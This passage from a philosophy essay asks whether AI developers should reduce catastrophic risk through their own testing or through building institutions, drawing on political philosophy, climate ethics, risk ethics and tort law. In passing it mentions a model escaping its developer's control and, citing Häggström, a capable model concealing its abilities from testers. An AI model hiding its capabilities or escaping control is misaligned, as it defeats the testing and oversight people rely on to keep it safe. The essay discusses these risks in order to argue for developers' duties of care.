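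A developer's case illustrates his point. A theory that offers only principles for legislation gives a developer no guidance about a release that the legislation permits. To give guidance, it needs principles for conduct, such as Rawls's natural duties, and not everyone will share them. That may be a major problem for a theory of how to live with moral disagreement, but it is a smaller one here, because a duty not to expose people to serious danger is about as widely shared as any moral principle.

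### Some goods exist only through institutions

Dualists also reply that direct action can't replace institutions, because some of what justice requires doesn't exist without them. Nobody can legally own a house, for example, where there is no property law. Freeman, in *The Social and Institutional Bases of Distributive Justice*, argues that distributive justice rests on such institutions, the laws and rules that make possession, production and exchange possible. A generous person can give a tenant money, but not a publicly known right to stay in her flat or equal standing with her landlord in court.

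Kok-Chor Tan offers a more specific defence of focusing on institutions. He is a luck egalitarian, meaning he thinks economic inequalities are unjust when they reflect people's luck rather than their choices. Critics object that this view would oblige society to correct all bad luck. Tan (2014), in *Luck and Institutions*, answers that justice is concerned with how institutions turn luck into social advantage or disadvantage, not with luck as such. Being born with a weak leg is bad luck, but on his account it becomes a matter of justice when the rules of the economy turn it into poverty.

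Tan doesn't think this limits justice to democracies. Christian Schemmel had objected that an institutional version of luck egalitarianism collapses into the rival view that equality matters because citizens of a democracy owe each other rules they can all justify. Tan replies that his version requires only institutions that turn arbitrary facts about people into advantages, whether or not they are democratic. He bases it on the moral equality of persons, a principle he thinks could unify social justice as a whole.

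The limits of Tan's theory matter most for catastrophic risk. His principle covers only the distribution of economic goods among people whose basic needs are already met. Tan holds that we have other moral reasons to help someone who faces destitution because of her own bad choices, and he assigns these to a separate domain of humanity. An AI catastrophe would threaten people's lives, which come well before their fair share of income. The question of who should lower that risk therefore falls outside his theory, and a developer cannot use his defence of institutional justice to show that the job belongs to institutions alone.

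Part of this disagreement is about the word "justice". *On the Conceptual Status of Justice* argues that many disputes among egalitarians conceal a disagreement over whether justice means the moral rightness of institutions in particular. *Responsibility in Theories of Social Justice* describes a political conception on which questions of social justice arise only where people cooperate through institutions. On this conception, individuals still have moral responsibilities to each other outside institutions, but these aren't called obligations of social justice. A dualist who holds this conception and a monist could both tell the developer to do the three months' work, and disagree only about what to call the duty.

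In one sense, safety from catastrophe is more like a meal, which anyone with food can provide, than a legal right, which depends on institutions. Suppose a developer discovers that its model could help someone design a pathogen, and deletes the model. The people who would have died are alive. A company can therefore supply safety without any institution, at least as far as its own models are concerned.

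But people want more than low risk. Imagine two towns below dams that are equally likely to fail this year. In one, a landowner maintains the dam out of kindness. In the other, an inspector checks the dam every year, and residents can read the report and sue if the owner neglects the work. Residents of the second town have protection that they can demand and that doesn't depend on the owner's character or on who buys the land from him. Pogge makes the related point that a person's human right is fulfilled only when she has secure access to what it is a right to.

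A monist will reply, correctly, that some of this is just lower risk in future years, which already belongs in the calculation. But this reply leaves out the residents' standing to demand an explanation, which they would value even if they knew that the kind landowner would live forever. Monists can include this standing among the aims that institutions and people should promote, but then they must admit that a developer cannot supply it by improving its safeguards. Even a developer that gives outside auditors access by contract is relying on contract law, which is itself an institution.

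This standing is probably not worth a large increase in danger. If the inspected dam were three times as likely to burst, many residents would move to the other town. In the invented example, I doubt that many people would accept a thousand extra expected deaths for a 5% chance of a law. Standing gives developers a reason to help build public institutions even when they are already safe, but it doesn't mean that every dollar should go to the law first.

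### The parallel dispute about effective altruism

Philosophers have debated much the same choice about global poverty. The effective altruism movement encourages people to use evidence to do the most good with their money and time. Around 2015, critics including Amia Srinivasan and Lisa Herzog objected that it neglected institutional changes that could address the causes of poverty, and steered people towards charities that help the poor directly.

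In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey (2017) replies that any plausible version of this complaint is consistent with effective altruism's core commitments. If the evidence shows that political reform would do more good than mosquito nets, effective altruists should support reform, and Berkey allows that they might have to spend most of their resources on it. If the critics mean that people should work for reform even when its prospects are minimal and the nets would certainly help, they have to deny that people have less reason to contribute to an effort when it is less likely to succeed. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Berkey illustrates his view with a doctor on a battlefield, who should treat the wounded soldier and not just protest against the war.

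Berkey says that effective altruists should be open to institutional reform even when it is unlikely to succeed, because they already support work on existential risk that has a low probability of success but would do enormous good if it worked. He adds that reform takes time, so its benefits may go to future people while the people who would have received bed nets get nothing. Respect for today's poor therefore can't require us to prefer reform. People harmed by an AI model next year could likewise object to a developer that had devoted all its resources to a law that took effect the year after.

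Berkey's reply has the same structure as the monist's answer in the table, and it should convince anyone who wants reform however unlikely it is to succeed. It is less convincing about problems that several agents could solve only together. Berkey (2019) reports in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* that Alexander Dietz interprets the critique as a complaint that effective altruism is too individualistic and neglects collective obligations. Berkey answers that the other critics didn't mean this. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Broi considers Dietz's version less promising than it looks and says that it depends on a theoretical problem for act-utilitarianism, the view that each act should produce as much good as possible.

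Whatever the critics meant, the four developers could each make the right choice given what the others are doing and still leave the public in more danger than necessary. Suppose one developer acting alone gives the law a 5% chance of passing, while all four acting together would give it a 60% chance. Each calculates that, given what the others are doing, safeguards are the better use of its own money. If all four buy safeguards, the annual risk falls from 4% to 3.2%. If all four had supported the law instead, the expected annual risk would have fallen to 2.8%.

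This doesn't mean that one developer should support the law alone and hope the others join. Berkey rejects the claim that people generally have stronger reasons to do their part in a collective obligation than to help in other ways, regardless of what the others can be expected to do. The example supports his view, since a lone supporter gives up 0.2 points to gain 0.1. But a developer could ask its three rivals whether they would join, and promise its own support on condition that they do. Exploring this option takes little effort, but a method that only compares one developer's separate projects would leave it out.

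### Where the duties still differ

At 5%, the developer in the invented example should buy the safeguards. It still owes the public some cheaper things that the safeguards cannot replace. It should give legislators honest evidence, find out whether its rivals would jointly support the law, and not lobby against a rule that would give people a say over the risks they face. I think dualists are right that these duties do not disappear when another project has a better expected return.

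At 20% the question is harder. If the developer's own models are already acceptably safe and the safeguards would be an extra, the monist's arithmetic seems right and the money should go to the law. If the models are not acceptably safe, the developer is like the driver with bad brakes. Pogge holds that every agent, whether a person or an organisation, has stringent negative duties not to violate human rights, and that these duties exclude competing reasons from consideration. He mentions people who take greater risks when they drink and drive abroad because the victims would only be foreigners. Spending the money on a promising bill would hardly justify a developer in endangering people with its model.

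Neither of these differences shows that institutions and personal conduct need separate basic principles. A monist could value public standing, and could believe that the same principle against endangering people binds states and companies. Murphy's conclusion depends on a stronger assumption, that a developer contributes to justice only through the results it produces. Without that assumption, a developer that could reduce the risk more by acting directly has a strong reason to do so, but should still do some work on the law.

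## What is owed where adequate institutions do not exist?

Under Rawls's natural duty of justice, the developer in the three-month case has few rules to obey, so it must mainly help establish the missing ones. Laura Valentini argues in *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances* (2021) that this duty often becomes lighter as institutions get worse. In her view, when institutions are bad because most people won't do their part, justice requires less of the few who would, and sometimes nothing at all.

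Valentini, writing about distributive justice, compares three contexts. "Sweden Plus" is an imaginary state that secures all its citizens' social and economic rights, so people there only have to obey the law. The United Kingdom could secure those rights more fully than it does, and she cites an estimate of 4.6 million people in persistent poverty there. In the "Global Arena", meaning the world as a whole, no institution can secure those rights for everyone. AI safety resembles the last two contexts. The US government could enforce a safety standard but hasn't set one, and no existing body could enforce one on every developer in the world.

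Valentini says that no single person can make a society's distribution just, because that takes the power to determine what many other people do. Principles of distributive justice therefore apply first to states, and to individuals only through the natural duty of justice. If taxes on the rich are too low, justice requires a rich woman to campaign for higher taxes, not to send money to poor people herself.

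### Who may demand help?

Valentini argues that a second duty, beneficence, applies where duties of justice do not. She explains the difference with two stories. In one, Jenny runs a company that delivers food to disabled people, and Carl has paid for the service and depends on it. He has a right to his meals, so he can demand them, and the state may force Jenny to deliver. In the other, Carl is a malnourished stranger in a country Jenny is visiting. She would act wrongly by ignoring him, but the food she gives him is her own. He can ask for it but is not entitled to it, and he should be grateful if she helps.

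Beneficence is still a duty, then, but nobody has a right to it. Valentini thinks it is less stringent than justice when the stakes are equal, and that forcing someone to perform it always wrongs that person to some extent, though force may still be justified. Suppose five people are drowning in a lake, five bystanders could each rescue one, and some of the bystanders walk away. Valentini would allow someone to force the remaining bystanders to rescue more than one person each, because lives are at stake. But whoever forced them should apologise, and any compensation should ideally come from those who left.

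A duty of beneficence can also be a reason to work on institutions. If a new law would help people in need more than a donation would, a beneficent person should support the law. Valentini distinguishes duties of justice from duties of beneficence by whether the beneficiaries are receiving what is already theirs. Either duty can lead a person to give money directly or to campaign.

### When others do not do their part

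Valentini's main example is a fairly good university whose rigid contracts prevent lecturers from covering for absent colleagues. When someone is away, classes are cancelled and marks come back late, which mildly violates the students' rights. Seventy percent of the staff campaign for more flexible contracts while 30% do nothing. The 70% could still win the reform with some extra effort. Valentini thinks it may well be right for them to make that effort, but that the students can't demand it from them. The students have a complaint against the university, and against the 30% in particular.

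She would judge differently if everyone at the university had accepted a role that included covering for colleagues. A professor who then refused to replace an absent colleague at a meeting about the reform would breach a duty of justice, because his role would give other people a claim on him. A contract can create the same kind of claim, so an AI developer that had agreed to cover for any partner that dropped out of a joint safety project would owe the extra work as a matter of justice.

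Valentini applies the same reasoning to a whole country. Whether citizens must make up for others depends on how their society understands citizenship, and she suspects that British citizens don't have to. Critics may object that poverty is much worse than a late essay mark. She answers that higher stakes can make a duty weightier, but they don't give anyone a right to demand that others fulfil it.

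Valentini argues that even the duty of people who want reform to do their fair share can lapse. She imagines a shopkeeper, John, who has come to believe that Britain is unjust. His fair share of reform would cost him enough to delay refurbishing his shop. But reform needs a critical mass of supporters, about 70% of the population will do nothing, and John can be virtually certain that his money would be wasted. Valentini thinks it would be inefficient and unfair to insist that he pay, and concludes that justice permits him to do nothing.

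She limits this permission in several ways. It does not apply if John merely doubts that he will succeed. Unless the effort is plainly pointless, he should signal that he is willing to help, since otherwise everyone might stay at home believing that nobody else would come. People who share responsibility for an injustice may have to campaign even without hope, if that is the most credible way to express regret. John also still has the money he would have spent on reform. If giving £200 to Oxfam on top of that spending would have been a considerable sacrifice, he can now afford to give more, and beneficence requires him to do so.

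The students can at least blame the university, but in the Global Arena there may be no one to blame. Valentini imagines a boulder that traps a couple in a cave while a group of tourists picnic outside. Together the tourists could easily move it, but one person pushing alone would achieve nothing and might do harm. None of them is willing to help, and they all know it. The couple suffer brain damage before rescuers arrive. Valentini calls the tourists bad moral agents, but says that none of them broke a duty to push, because none could have helped without the others.

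Murphy would limit what people owe even further. Valentini relies on the duty of beneficence to make up for the limits of justice, but Murphy denies that anyone's share of that duty grows when others fail to do theirs.

Suppose six developers should each contribute $100 million to a public testing centre that costs $600 million, and two refuse. The other four could still build it by paying $150 million each. Valentini would say that justice requires only the first $100 million from each, but beneficence may require the extra $50 million. On Murphy's view, neither justice nor beneficence requires it, so the four would owe only $100 million each and the centre would be $200 million short.

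It is unfair for the four to have to do the share the two left undone, and Murphy is right to object. But his condition seems too lenient when lives are at stake and helping would not require great sacrifice. A bystander who has pulled one person out of the lake and could easily pull out another shouldn't stop because the second rescue was someone else's share.

### Why it is hard to give the public a duty

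Behind much of this discussion is an assumption that de Haan and Schwenkenbecher, in *Duties to Promote Just Institutions and the Citizenry as an Unorganized Group*, call the "Simple View". On this view, the citizens of a country together have a duty to create or promote just institutions, and each of them must do their part. It works well in a referendum. When Australians voted on marriage equality in 2017, a citizen who supported it knew what to do, and voting cost very little. But de Haan and Schwenkenbecher raise five problems for the view in harder cases:

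- It doesn't explain how citizens are related to their state. If they have the duty as members of the state, it may not permit civil disobedience, whereas a duty based on their ability to act together might.
- The citizenry may be unable to hold a duty at all. It has no decision procedure of its own, and many philosophers think that only agents who can weigh moral reasons and control what they do can have duties.
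- Large unorganised groups find it hard to act together. People have less reason to join an effort that hasn't started, and it may fail even if they do, for instance because extremists join a protest and blur its message.
- Without some method of dividing the work, people can't tell what their part is or when they have finished it.
- Reasonable people disagree about which institutions are just and how to replace them. If each person promotes what he or she reasonably thinks best, their duties may conflict.

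The paper doesn't present these problems as insurmountable. It concludes that a general duty to promote just institutions may seldom become a firm requirement on ordinary citizens, and that nobody should normally enforce it.

### Do these limits protect a developer?

John's permission depends on his being one shopkeeper among tens of millions of people. A large AI developer has a budget, a legal department, and executives who can commit the whole company. Valentini says that corporations can typically deliberate about moral reasons and act on them. She also allows that efforts to build global institutions may be less futile for an actor as influential as China or the United States. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher say that a prime minister very plausibly has a duty to cause just institutions to exist, and that wealthy lobbyists perhaps have a duty to make decision-makers act.

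No AI company is as powerful as China, but a leading developer can get a meeting with the legislators drafting a bill and show them evidence that nobody else has. The developer can seldom be virtually certain that this will be pointless. John is excused because he would almost certainly fail, and even a bill with a 5% chance of passing doesn't meet that standard. The tourists outside the cave also know that nobody will help, while a developer that has never asked its rivals doesn't know whether they would.

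Most of the difficulties with the Simple View also shrink when the group is small. Each developer is already an organised agent, so there is no need to explain how an unorganised crowd could have a duty. A handful of companies can also divide a task in a way that a nation can't. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher borrow four guides to a person's share from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young: power, privilege, interest and the ability to act together. A leading developer has far more power and privilege than nearly any citizen, and it can act with its rivals more easily than citizens can act with one another. Its interests may be a problem, since it could lose money from the reform it ought to support.

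Valentini's argument would excuse a developer in some cases. Suppose a bill has no realistic chance because the leaders of both parties have refused to consider it, and supporting it properly would cost $20 million. The company need not spend the money on that bill. But that leaves it $20 million better off than if it had paid its share, so on Valentini's account it can afford to do more for other people, perhaps by paying for safety research that its rivals can use. If the company helped create the impasse by lobbying against earlier bills, it might also owe some public support for reform as an expression of regret.

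None of this would excuse the developer from the three months of testing. Unlike the tourist who can't move the boulder alone, a developer can test and repair its own model whether or not others do the same. This work also may not count as beneficence. If it did, the public could only ask for it and should be grateful for it, and a law requiring it would wrong the company to some extent. Hardly anyone thinks a law requiring working brakes wrongs carmakers. Paying for a rival's share of the testing centre is plausibly beneficence, but making one's own product safe seems more like fulfilling a duty not to endanger people.

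### How experts assign responsibility

Many specialists in AI risk also expect a great deal of developers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, a survey in which participants can revise their answers between rounds after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each of the 24 risks.

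The study's participants scored seven kinds of actor from 1, "not at all responsible" for addressing a risk, to 5, "primarily responsible". Developers of general-purpose AI received median scores of 4 or 5 on nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies received 4 or 5 on most. "Affected stakeholders", such as consumers and employees who are subject to decisions made with AI, mostly received 2 or 3, yet their median scores for vulnerability were 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. One participant wrote that these people lack "both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

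These scores don't settle the moral question. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence, and didn't ask about each separately. A participant could therefore give developers a 5 for being best able to fix a model without believing that they must do so at their own expense. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The researchers also note that disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so further data would not resolve them.

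Still, the scores count against treating developers like members of the public, who are excused because they are weak. The experts gave both developers and governments high scores, so the scores also give little reason to choose between them. According to the study, competition could weaken both at once, by making precaution costly for developers and tempting them to press governments for weaker regulation. Developers can therefore use the same influence that deprives them of John's excuse to make institutions worse.

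### Which reforms would help?

Reasonable disagreement remains a problem even for a small group of well-organised companies. Two developers could sincerely disagree about whether the FRONTIER Act should block stricter state laws, and a general duty to promote just institutions doesn't show that either is wrong.

It is also difficult to predict what any reform would do. In *Social Reform in a Complex World* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2020), Jacob Barrett considers two ways of choosing reforms. One is to find particular injustices and fix them. The other, which he calls ideal theory, is to work out the best institutions we could ever achieve and move towards them. Barrett thinks the first is too short-sighted on its own and the second requires knowledge nobody has.

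One reason is that institutions interact, so two changes that would each help alone may do harm together. For example, a law that requires developers to report incidents might make AI safer, and so might a law that makes them pay for any damage. But if victims could use the reports in court, developers might look less hard for incidents.

Reforms also affect which later reforms are possible. Barrett discusses lock-in, where a change creates groups with an interest in keeping it, and backlash, where people respond by trying to reverse it. An audit requirement could create a profitable auditing industry that resists better forms of inspection. A strict licensing law might be repealed and leave legislators unwilling to try again. Small errors in predicting each step carry over into the next, so predictions become less reliable as reforms get larger and further in the future.

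This uncertainty gives a developer some reason to put its own testing first when it has to choose, because it can predict the results of three months of work on a known fault much better than the effects of a statute after ten years. But uncertainty doesn't justify leaving institutions alone, since the effects of doing nothing are also hard to predict. Barrett proposes making institutions "better at getting better" by letting them try many promising solutions, keep those that work and learn from those that don't. On that view, a developer should be wary of a federal bill that stops states from experimenting, unless the bill provides another way to find and correct mistakes. It should also support review dates and the publication of test results, whichever standard it prefers.

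Barrett and Buchanan (2023), in *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World*, defend experiments as a way to learn both how to reach social goals and which goals are worth pursuing. They warn that an experiment may yield no relevant information, and that people may never run the most informative ones. Catastrophic risk makes the approach harder still, because a government can repeal a minimum wage if jobs disappear but can't reverse a catastrophe that has killed millions. Regulators can experiment with reporting forms or kinds of audit, but they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether the testing standard was too low.

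### The comparison with climate change

Climate ethics has the most developed debate about what to do while adequate institutions are missing. In "It's Not My Fault" (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday just for fun. He can't find a convincing principle that makes it wrong, since one drive makes no real difference to global warming. He argues that people should instead get their governments to act. A developer could try the same argument about a release.

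Elizabeth Cripps distinguishes three kinds of duty in *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* (2013): promotional duties to help bring about collective action, mimicking duties to do what a fair collective scheme would require, and direct duties to reduce the harm or help its victims oneself. A motorist could campaign for a carbon tax, drive less, or pay for flood defences. A developer could back a safety law, test its model as if the law were already in force, or pay for protective equipment in case of a pandemic. Cripps uses "direct" more narrowly than this discussion has, since she would class the three months of testing as a mimicking duty. She gives priority to promotional duties, which makes sense for a motorist because one person's cuts achieve so little.

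That reason doesn't apply to a developer. One drive adds a tiny amount to a total that billions of people produce, while a single model might cause a catastrophe even if every other developer had been careful. Other people's cuts can also substitute for a motorist's, but if a developer doesn't repair a model it has released, its rivals can't compensate by repairing theirs, because the fault is still there.

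Greenhouse gas emissions are also easier to divide up than catastrophic risk from AI. De Haan and Schwenkenbecher describe a German advisory council that set a global emissions budget and gave each country a share. Nobody can measure catastrophic risk from AI well enough to divide it like that. If six developers each promised to stay within a sixth of the tolerable risk, they would have no reliable way to tell whether they had kept the promise. So a developer that wants to mimic a future law has to guess what the law would require, and it may guess in its own favour.

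A large AI developer is more like a high-emitting country or a large oil company than a motorist. Climate ethicists have proposed dividing responsibility according to effectiveness, ability, desert, equality or need. Under the first three, large AI developers seem to bear much of it, because they have the expertise and the money and are creating the risk, although desert here would have to be based on future harm that may never happen. Equality would spread responsibility more widely.

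Need is harder to apply to AI than to climate policy. In climate policy, it usually means that poor countries should pay less, which is sensible when responsibility is mainly a cost. But responsibility for AI rules also brings influence over them. If the public has no part in writing those rules because it is too vulnerable or knows too little, the companies that create the risk will write them. A developer's duty to help build institutions should therefore include giving evidence in public and helping to fund a regulator through a levy the developer doesn't control, but not choosing the standard the regulator will use to judge its models.

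## Is reducing catastrophic risk simply a duty not to endanger people?

Most of the dispute about justice concerns who should ensure people get a fair share of benefits and burdens. A developer's own model raises a simpler issue, because the developer may be the source of the danger. Someone who keeps a tiger in a flat owes it to the neighbours to lock the door, even if the town has no rule about tigers. If releasing a model early is like leaving that door open, the developer's duty to do the three months' work doesn't depend on any theory of fair shares.

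An institutionalist can accept that reducing catastrophic risk is simply a duty not to endanger people, since the natural duties Rawls lists bind people who never agreed to them. He calls a promise not to kill "ludicrously redundant" in normal circumstances, so a developer that never signed a safety pledge has the same duty not to kill people as one that did. Rawls also allows that people choosing principles for their society could settle many of the natural duties before the principles for the basic structure, without changing the principles much. The duty to support just institutions is an exception, because it presupposes an account of which institutions are just.

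Ferretti can prefer regulation and still hold that no company may release a model that is likely to kill people. Institutionalism would rule this out only if it held that companies have no moral duties except those institutions give them. That would be an odd view, since it would make poisoning a river acceptable until a government existed to forbid it.

### Which risks are the developer's own?

The duty not to endanger people covers the danger that a developer adds to the world. The clearest case is a model that escapes its developer's control. Misuse is less clear, because someone else commits the harmful act. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies should stay responsible when others misuse their systems, just as a nuclear plant's operator is liable for harm that third parties cause if the plant's security was inadequate. That seems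 right if thieves steal a badly guarded model or a customer uses it to design a pathogen he could not have designed without it, but wrong if the model only gave him information he could have found in any library.

A developer that helps to reduce dangers it did not create, such as those from a rival's model or a natural pandemic, is giving aid, which falls under the duty of beneficence. Suppose it has built a filter that catches attempts to design pathogens. The duty not to endanger may require it to install the filter on its own model. Giving the filter to rivals would be aid, though doing so might be so easy and useful that refusing would be hard to defend.

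If a developer publishes a training method that makes rivals' models more dangerous, it has contributed to the danger, so that risk counts as one of its own. The developer may reply that someone else would have discovered the method anyway, but that claim about competition needs evidence.

### One chance in a thousand

Suppose that releasing the model today carries a 0.1% chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to eight million expected deaths. Some well-known estimates of the danger from AI as a whole are much higher. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio as putting it at 20%. A single release would account for only part of that danger.

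About 60 million people die each year from all causes, or 15 million in three months. If three months of work would remove the whole 0.1% risk, an early release would have to prevent more than half of the world's deaths during those months to break even.

People who judge a risk by its expected harm would treat that comparison as decisive. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, describes this as the dominant approach in risk analysis, on which a risk is acceptable if the total benefits outweigh the total harms, weighted by their probability. He says the most common argument for it concerns the long run. If analysts expect 300 traffic deaths a year with compulsory seat belts and 400 without them, the belts will save about 100 people a year, because luck evens out over so many accidents. Extinction can happen only once, so luck can't even out. Hansson concludes that for a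 unique event, taken by itself, there is no compelling reason to choose the option with the best expected result.

Hansson also objects that adding up expected deaths ignores who bears the danger. In his example, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in a repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected deaths are 0.9 and 10, so a manager who wanted to minimize them would send the repairman. Hansson thinks a rational manager might refuse because it would be unfair to the repairman.

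In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström takes a position in between. He gives expected deaths "very serious weight" but won't condemn a one-in-a-million risk of extinction on that basis alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to well-known paradoxes. That worry is much weaker at one in a thousand, since people make sensible decisions about risks of that size when they buy insurance or agree to an operation.

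### Rights and complaints

If the developer releases the model and nothing happens, has it wronged anyone? Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, argues that imposing a risk on people affects their interest in autonomy even when no harm follows. Someone who lays traps where others might walk limits their options even if nobody ever steps on one. Oberdiek (2017), in *Imposing risk*, defends a right against such treatment. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online law journal, finds the autonomy argument unconvincing and doubts that a risk reduces anyone's autonomy if nobody notices it and it never turns into harm.

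A developer doesn't need to settle that dispute, because it has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. Hansson gives the example of an engineer who leaves a bridge unreinforced although it has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. Most people would say she acted wrongly even if the bridge held.

Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think an act is right only if one could justify it to each person it affects. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up, so a total of eight million expected deaths can't be decisive for them. But they disagree about whether to assess complaints before or after the event.

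Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) explains the disagreement with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they get one of two vaccines. One vaccine saves them all but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying.

On the after-the-event view, doctors should use the first vaccine, because the second will almost certainly kill some child, whose complaint would be stronger than one about a paralysed leg. Frick takes the before-the-event view, which discounts each complaint by its probability. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the second vaccine gives every child a prospect worth 9.99, so doctors should use it.

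Rüger accepts that Frick's argument is seductive but thinks it has a bad consequence. Suppose a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose between letting him kill the one in the weakest box and letting him disfigure the other 25, whose lives would then be worth 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, both kinds of contractualist tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, letting him kill one unknown hostage gives each of the 26 a prospect worth about 9.62, against 9.52 if he disfigures 25 of them. On Frick's view you should then let someone die, and Rüger can't see why opaque glass should change the answer.

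The two views differ less about extinction. The children's risks are independent, so at least one child will almost certainly die. But an AI that might kill everyone will kill either all of us or none, so the chance that anybody dies is the same 0.1% that each person faces. If contractualists of the second kind discount for that chance, they will reach much the same verdict as Frick. If they refuse to discount at all, they must forbid the release, but they may also have to forbid many ordinary activities. *The Luckless and the Doomed* tries to solve that problem for them.

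Frick's approach has a worse problem here. Suppose a patient would lose a 5% chance of survival if the developer waited three months. Her complaint against waiting would be fifty times as strong as anyone's complaint against a 0.1% risk of extinction. Since contractualists don't add complaints together, they seem to have to favour the release, even if she is the only patient who would benefit. That is very hard to accept, because the number of people at risk must matter when one choice endangers everyone alive, even if Hansson is right that other things matter too.

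Hansson's own proposal begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by other people. He thinks others may override this right only when the exposure is part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but each of them also gains from being allowed to drive. The requirement that the system be equitable rules out a society where one class does all the dangerous work and ends up barely better off than it would be alone. An AI release that endangers everyone while most of the gains go to customers and shareholders would have trouble meeting this test.

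### The reckless taxi driver

Writing in August 2025 about whether Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, should release GPT-5, Häggström compares him with a taxi driver who sees a bridge starting to lift. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers, a family of three, whether he should try it, and they say no. Häggström notes that in Altman's case nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability of disaster, far more was at stake, and Altman had asked few or none of the people he might be endangering. He thinks all three differences gave Altman an even stronger obligation than the driver to hold back.

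The comparison is weakest on the benefits. The jump is obviously wrong partly because it saves only five minutes. A driver taking a dying passenger to hospital might reasonably accept a 1% risk if everyone in the car agreed, and a developer will say that its model is more like the hospital trip. The fact that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5 doesn't show that the decision was right, just as a safe landing wouldn't show that the driver was right to jump.

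Häggström puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show convincingly before deployment that the risk is small. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) places the same burden on anyone who wants to build general AI, on the more speculative ground that general intelligence may not have been an evolutionary advantage. Hansson uses an everyday example to argue for requiring more evidence when more is at stake. He might check a revolver and say he knows it is empty, but he would still refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger.

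William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, says in *Principles for the AGI Race* that people should not impose significant risks on others "without overwhelming evidence of net benefit". In his view, benefits 1.1 times as large as the downsides wouldn't be enough, though ten times might be. He also wants independent reviewers to check the case. He ranks types of evidence from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down to "vibes". Near the bottom are cases where developers suppressed a model's dangerous behaviour without understanding it. So three months of patching might not satisfy him if the developer still couldn't explain the fault.

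Before the first nuclear test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Saunders could accept the test because he thinks the calculations had ruled that out beyond reasonable doubt. Häggström says that the people in charge didn't know it was safe, and he quotes the physicists' own report, which called further work on the subject "highly desirable". They disagree even though the danger was a matter of known physics, and an AI developer's staff have much less theory to go on.

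Häggström also doubts that current tests could ever provide the evidence he wants. No finite set of tests can cover everything users will try, a capable model might conceal its abilities, and the testers are exposed to the model before anyone has shown it is safe. If he is right, finishing the three months wouldn't prove that the developer may release the model. But the work would still be worth doing if it found faults the developer could repair.

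### Negligence and fiduciary duty

American courts already recognise a duty to take care that doesn't depend on a safety statute. According to Kierans and colleagues, judges often look to an industry's customs when deciding what care a company owed, but customs can't override reasonable practice. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one. A radio would have cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't defend a careless release just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues think voluntary standards may also carry legal weight, because they can help a court decide what is reasonable.

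Victims normally sue for negligence after a harm has happened, but nobody could sue after extinction. Even a much smaller catastrophe could bankrupt a developer before it had paid most of the victims. US law caps the liability of nuclear operators at the most insurance the industry can buy, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the danger itself.

Professional ethics is another source of direct duties. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has undertaken to act in someone else's interests. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers become fiduciaries when they design an assistant that presents itself as acting for its users and invites them to rely on it over time. They then owe those users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. A trustee who puts trust money into a business she profits from is disloyal even if the investment does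 well. Lange thinks a developer is likewise disloyal if it lets its interest in keeping people engaged distort an assistant's answers.

Developers owe these duties to users, not to humanity, and the harms Lange discusses include delusion and emotional dependence. Someone who has never used the model hasn't relied on any undertaking by its developer. Loyalty to a user could conflict with public safety if the user wanted help with something dangerous. The argument therefore can't support a general duty to prevent catastrophe.

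Part of Lange's account of care is still useful by analogy. A fiduciary has to find out what she reasonably can, so a developer that could detect a pattern of harm but doesn't look is already in breach. Lange also wants outsiders with access to the developer's data and cost models to judge any claim that more monitoring is too expensive. Both ideas fit the three-month case, where the developer profits from not finding a fault and also claims that it can't afford to look.

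### Who sets the limit?

Every useful activity imposes some risk. Driving to work carries a small risk of killing a stranger, and Häggström notes that even crossing the street could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe. A right against all risk would therefore forbid nearly everything. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers two responses to this objection: setting a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, or allowing people to infringe the right as long as they owe compensation. It finds serious practical problems with both and concludes that the objection seems fatal unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold. Compensation also can't address extinction, because nobody would be left to receive it.

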